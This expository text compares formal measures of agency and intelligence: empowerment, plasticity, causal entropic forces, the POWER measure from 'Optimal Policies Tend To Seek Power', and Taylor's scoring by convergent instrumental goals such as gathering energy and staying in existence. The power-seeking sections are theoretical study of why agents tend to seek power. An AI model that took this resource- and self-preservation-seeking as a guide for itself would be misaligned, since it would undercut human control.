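The wall is a better place to be than the corridor with the exact sensor, but the corridor is better with the column sensor, even though the agent can make the same moves with either one.

Klyubin and colleagues give the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. Both actions have the same result for someone who looks only at the page, but different results for someone who also feels which hand is moving. In one of their simulations, which Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can push a box around a grid. When the agent senses only its own position, every cell has the same empowerment. When it also senses the box, the cells near the box have the highest empowerment, because different routes to the same cell can leave the box in different places.

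Empowerment also depends on how many steps the agent is allowed. In a 10-by-10 maze, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells), depending on where the agent starts. With one step, an agent in a tiny room may score the same as one in an open field. With 100 steps, an agent in the maze can reach every cell from any other, so all positions score 6.6 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one place to another.

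### Rating the position or the agent

A chess grandmaster and a beginner playing from the same position have the same legal moves and therefore the same empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to measure what an agent could do, not what it does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between a body and its environment, and explicitly not as a score for whatever controls the body. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly explains that the maximum in the formula is used to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do there.

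If the agent is rated on the actions it actually takes, instead of the maximum over all possible ones, an agent that moves at random can score higher than one that heads for the exit. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) allow this kind of rating as a special case of their definition in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. From the cell against the east wall, an agent that chooses among the five moves at random gets 1.92 bits out of a possible 2. One that always takes the best step towards the exit gets 0, because its move was never in doubt and so the sensor reading adds no information about it.

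Another way is to compare where agents go. A tester could start two robots with identical bodies in the same corridor and measure the empowerment of the places they reach. This would separate skill from strength and from a lucky start. But it would also impose having options as a goal, so a bird that squeezes into a narrow nest hole to feed its chicks would lose points. Salge and colleagues similarly concede that a program that maximises empowerment won't go where someone wants it to go if that place offers few options.

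### Plasticity

Abel and colleagues also measure influence in the other direction, from what the agent observes to what it does. An agent's *plasticity* is the most information that its observations can pass to its later actions, across a set of environments the tester chooses. Unlike ordinary empowerment, plasticity describes a particular agent. A recording of a grandmaster's moves has a plasticity of zero, because nothing the opponent does changes the next move.

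An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa, because each one's outputs are the other's inputs. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, which raises both her empowerment and Bob's plasticity, meaning how much her bets could influence him.

There is a proof that an agent can't maximize both how much it learns from its surroundings and how much it controls them over the same stretch of time. The accompanying example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. In the rightmost room, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can't learn anything from the light that its own actions didn't determine. The rooms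 between them mix the two. A mouse can alternate between learning and controlling, but anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much weight to give each.

High plasticity also doesn't require good judgement. If the mouse copies the random light, turning left when it is on and right when it is off, it gets 1 bit per step, while a mouse that works out that the light is random and ignores it gets 0. The measure can also miss learning. In an environment without randomness, every agent has zero plasticity, because no observation could have been different, so a mouse that learns a fixed maze perfectly scores the same as one that learns nothing. Abel and colleagues think that measuring how observations affect an agent's memory or beliefs, instead of its actions, could solve this problem.

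They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both. Whether a weather vane qualifies depends on what we treat as its input. If the input is the wind's direction, turning the pointer doesn't change it, so the vane has no empowerment. If the input is the push of the air on its tail, turning the pointer does change it, and the vane may qualify.

### A force towards more futures

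Salge and colleagues use empowerment to choose actions as well as to score places. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, propose a similar principle in the language of physics. They imagine a force that pushes a system towards states from which it could follow a greater variety of future paths:

force = T × slope of S(x, τ)

S is the entropy of the paths the system could take from its present state x over a time τ. It is high when many paths are about equally likely. T sets the strength of the force, and the slope gives the direction in which S rises fastest.

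Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four simple systems. A particle moved to the centre of its box. A cart swung up a hanging pole and kept it balanced, which made it easier to send the pole to any other angle. In a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, one disc was too big to enter a tube, so it knocked a smaller disc inside and released a third. In the last simulation, two discs in separate compartments pushed down on the ends of a string at the same time, which brought another disc within reach of both. The researchers say that, to their knowledge, no simple physical process had completed such animal tests before.

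The comparison with animals overstates what the simulation did. A crow has to find out what a stick can do, whereas the simulation calculated the force from the puzzle's own laws of motion. In Chollet's terms, the disc had enormous priors. Solving these puzzles also happened to open up more possibilities. If releasing the third disc had trapped the first one in a corner, the same principle would have favoured leaving the third disc in the tube. The behaviour appeared when τ was long enough, which for the pole meant longer than it takes to swing through half a circle. The complexity researcher Simon DeDeo told Inside Science that the paper was provocative but "not science as usual".

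In *Comment*, Kappen (2013) objects that the formula shouldn't produce any force in these examples. The simulated systems receive random kicks, and the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each kick adds. If a kick adds 3 bits wherever the particle is, ten kicks add 30 bits whether the particle starts in the corner of the box or at the centre. The entropy is then the same everywhere, so no force pushes the particle inwards. Bouncing off a wall doesn't change this, because a bounce only replaces a path with its mirror image.

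This argument treats time as a series of small steps. In continuous time, the entropy becomes infinite, so researchers usually compare the paths with those of a reference system. Kappen points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify one. He allows that hidden variables might explain the results with the tool and the string, but not those with the particle and the pole. He objects to this formula, not to the general idea of keeping options open. Salge and colleagues report that programs that maximise empowerment also balance poles.

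### POWER

Neither empowerment nor path entropy distinguishes valuable options from worthless ones. A choice between 50 identical grey rooms counts for more than a choice between a hospital and a prison. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, deal with this by bringing goals back in large numbers. Their measure, POWER, is how well an ideal agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals:

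POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Each goal is a reward function R, which gives every position a reward. V(s) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from position s, where each reward is multiplied by γ for every step of delay. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current position, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit when the agent is very patient, meaning γ is close to 1.

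Suppose every position's reward is an independent random number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its position has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can go to either of two positions and stay there, it can pick the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three positions to choose from, its POWER is 3/4.

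An agent's POWER can also depend on how patient it is. If an agent can either stay where it is or visit a neighbouring position that it must leave immediately, its POWER is close to 2/3 when it cares only about the next step. Its POWER falls towards 7/12 as it becomes more patient, because it can occupy the neighbouring position only half the time.

The distribution of goals matters much more. Suppose room P leads to A or B, and room Q leads to C, D or E. With the random rewards above, Q scores 3/4 and P scores 2/3. If A's reward is always 1 and the others stay random, P scores 1 and Q still scores 3/4. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to this choice. A distribution that rewards only being in an inescapable dead end gives that dead end the most POWER.

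Turner and colleagues still argue that "most" goals favour having more options. For example, one goal might give a reward of 1 for reaching A and nothing for reaching anywhere else. Moving the 1 to each of the other places in turn gives five goals, including the original. P is better for two of them and Q for three. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any starting goal, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour Q as favour P, provided that Q's set of options contains a copy of P's.

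The proof depends on how someone divides the outcomes. If C, D and E are three corners of one room and the description doesn't distinguish them, Q has only one outcome and P has two. POWER also assumes an ideal agent, so, like empowerment, it rates the position. Turner and colleagues can compare an agent's actions by whether they lead to positions with more POWER, but they use this to study why agents might seek power and don't propose it as an intelligence metric.

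### Scoring an agent by what almost every goal needs

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposes measuring intelligence, roughly, as the extent to which an agent tends to achieve *convergent instrumental goals*. These are aims, such as acquiring energy or staying in existence, that help with most other goals.

She wants to avoid calling a paperclip maximiser stupid for making no staples. Highly capable paperclip and staple maximisers would both collect huge amounts of energy, perhaps from the stars, and behave much alike until they began turning it into different products. Scoring them on energy would therefore give them similar scores. She thinks universal intelligence can't do this, since not every agent wants rewards. She also thinks knowledge isn't enough, since people expect an intelligent agent to get things done as well.

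The words "tends to" keep an agent from being judged less intelligent because of bad luck. Like Legg and Hutter, Taylor would judge an agent across many environments instead of by one result.

Her proposal would also have researchers measure intelligence first and then ask how equally intelligent systems differ, whereas the usual approach is to find a system's goal and then measure how well the system pursues it. If two equally intelligent machines differ only in whether they make paperclips or staples, that difference serves as a goal. This approach would be useful for studying a mouse, whose goals are hard to separate out.

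Such a difference might appear in an agent that begins in a starting room, can go left or right, and then stays where it went. It values the left room at 3 and the right room at 5, so it must value the starting room at 5, the best it can reach from there. A researcher who raises the left room's value to 8 must also raise the starting room's to 8, and the agent then has different wants but plans just as well. Lowering only the starting room's value to 2 would make the values inconsistent. In a larger building, the agent might then avoid that room even when it needed to pass through it.

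So the values of the final rooms behave like a goal, and the other values follow from them. Taylor notes that the two are harder to separate when an agent can keep moving in loops. Some changes to an agent clearly do affect its intelligence. For example, a modification that makes it dig a ditch and refill it for no reason will leave it less time and energy for anything else.

### Goals that raise or lower the score

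Taylor's measure still depends partly on what an agent wants. Very impatient agents and agents that want to die quickly, which are already exceptions to the orthogonality thesis, would score badly even if they were good at getting what they wanted. More patience should usually raise the score, but an extremely patient agent might waste its resources on hopeless schemes to prevent the heat death of the universe.

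Less extreme goals cause the same problem. A mathematician who wants only to prove one theorem may need just a pencil, some paper and food, so she could score below a badly run oil company on this measure. Testing whether she would collect more resources if she wanted to means giving her another goal. Taylor's measure is fairer than counting staples, because far more goals require energy than require staples, but some systems still score lower because they want something else.

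Some goals could raise the score. Taylor imagines agents that will always believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in a way that, unknown to them, makes a working quantum computer. They would build powerful computers without understanding why these were powerful, and so might achieve more than agents with other goals. She admits this is a strange case. A more ordinary version is an agent that likes building varied and interesting things, which makes it more likely to stumble on unfamiliar physics.

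Averaging over many environments removes ordinary luck, but it may not remove this advantage, because the agents that want the special arrangement would succeed in every environment with quantum physics. A tester could include environments where the arrangement does nothing, but would then have to decide how much weight to give worlds whose physics differs from ours. Taylor also leaves open whether an agent should get credit for creating more capable agents that don't share its goals.

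### One question, one answer

Commenters on the proposal objected that convergent instrumental goals matter only in tasks with several steps. A system that answers one mathematics question has no reason or time to collect energy, yet a correct answer can be good evidence of intelligence. Taylor replied that tasks with many steps are more important, since inventing a new technology takes many steps. A tester could score single answers for accuracy, but then a system that deliberately answers wrongly would look unintelligent.

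The commenter who raised this wasn't satisfied. They argued that a task with many steps is a special kind of single task, in which each move leads to the same type of situation as the one before it, and that a definition of intelligence should cover the general case. This is a convincing objection to the proposal as a definition, because gathering resources looks more like something intelligent agents often do in long tasks than like what intelligence is. It could still be a useful measurement, much as a good school record is evidence of intelligence.

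Another comment raises the practical difficulty that different agents sense and affect different parts of the world, and the things they control overlap more only as they become more capable. Two machines that can harvest stars would control many of the same things, whereas a spider collects flies and a crow collects a much wider range of things. The measure may therefore work best for very capable systems, which nobody can test yet.

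A tester of real systems would also have to decide how to count resources. Suppose one company starts with 1,000 units of energy and ends with 1,100, while another starts with 10 and ends with 100. The larger company gained more, 100 units against 90, but the smaller one multiplied its supply by ten. Neither measure separates good decisions from other advantages, such as a strong body or a helpful army. If staying in existence counts heavily, bacteria may score highest, as in Legg and Hutter's remark about survival.

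### Is "most goals" a weighting in disguise?

Each of these measures gives weight to some possibilities over others. Empowerment counts every distinguishable sensor reading once. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that a system that follows the causal entropic principle treats all its available future paths as equally probable. POWER requires an explicit distribution of goals, and Taylor's use of "most" implies one.

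Even when all goals get equal weight, the result depends on how someone describes them. Taylor refers to *Bertrand's paradox*, a problem in probability. For example, each goal might require a square tile with sides of up to 1 metre, and tiles with sides over 50 centimetres might need a large kiln. The large kiln helps with half the goals if all side lengths are equally common, but with three quarters of them if all areas are equally common. Both descriptions treat the tiles evenly, but they might lead to different conclusions about whether the kiln is worth its cost.

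Some comparisons don't need a weighting of goals. Salge and colleagues begin by asking whether it's better to own a corkscrew. If the owner can leave it in a drawer without any disadvantage, they can still do everything they could do without it, and they can also open a bottle. Owning it can't make any goal harder to achieve, so the owner is no worse off under any weighting. Changing the sensor can't make the larger set of options score lower either. Opening a door in the east wall of the grid gives the agent five possible readings instead of four with the exact sensor, and three instead of two with the column sensor. With a sensor that reports only the row, the count stays at three because the door adds no new row.

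This argument holds only if one set of options includes the other and unused options have no drawbacks. An unused corkscrew, for example, still adds a little weight to a hiker's rucksack. A corkscrew and a screwdriver offer different options, so which is better depends on how often their owner expects to need each.

As with Goertzel's measure, people can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. If each goal rewards reaching just one of the five places A to E, room P ranks above room Q only when the goals for A and B together have more than half the total weight.

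A similar comparison between agents also needs evidence that they can use the resources they collect. Suppose two robots have the same body and starting position, and one collects more energy, wire and money than the other in every environment the tester tries. Changing the relative weights of these resources can't reverse the robots' ranking. But the robot that collects more may be unable to bend the wire into a paperclip, so the tester also has to ask it to make something.
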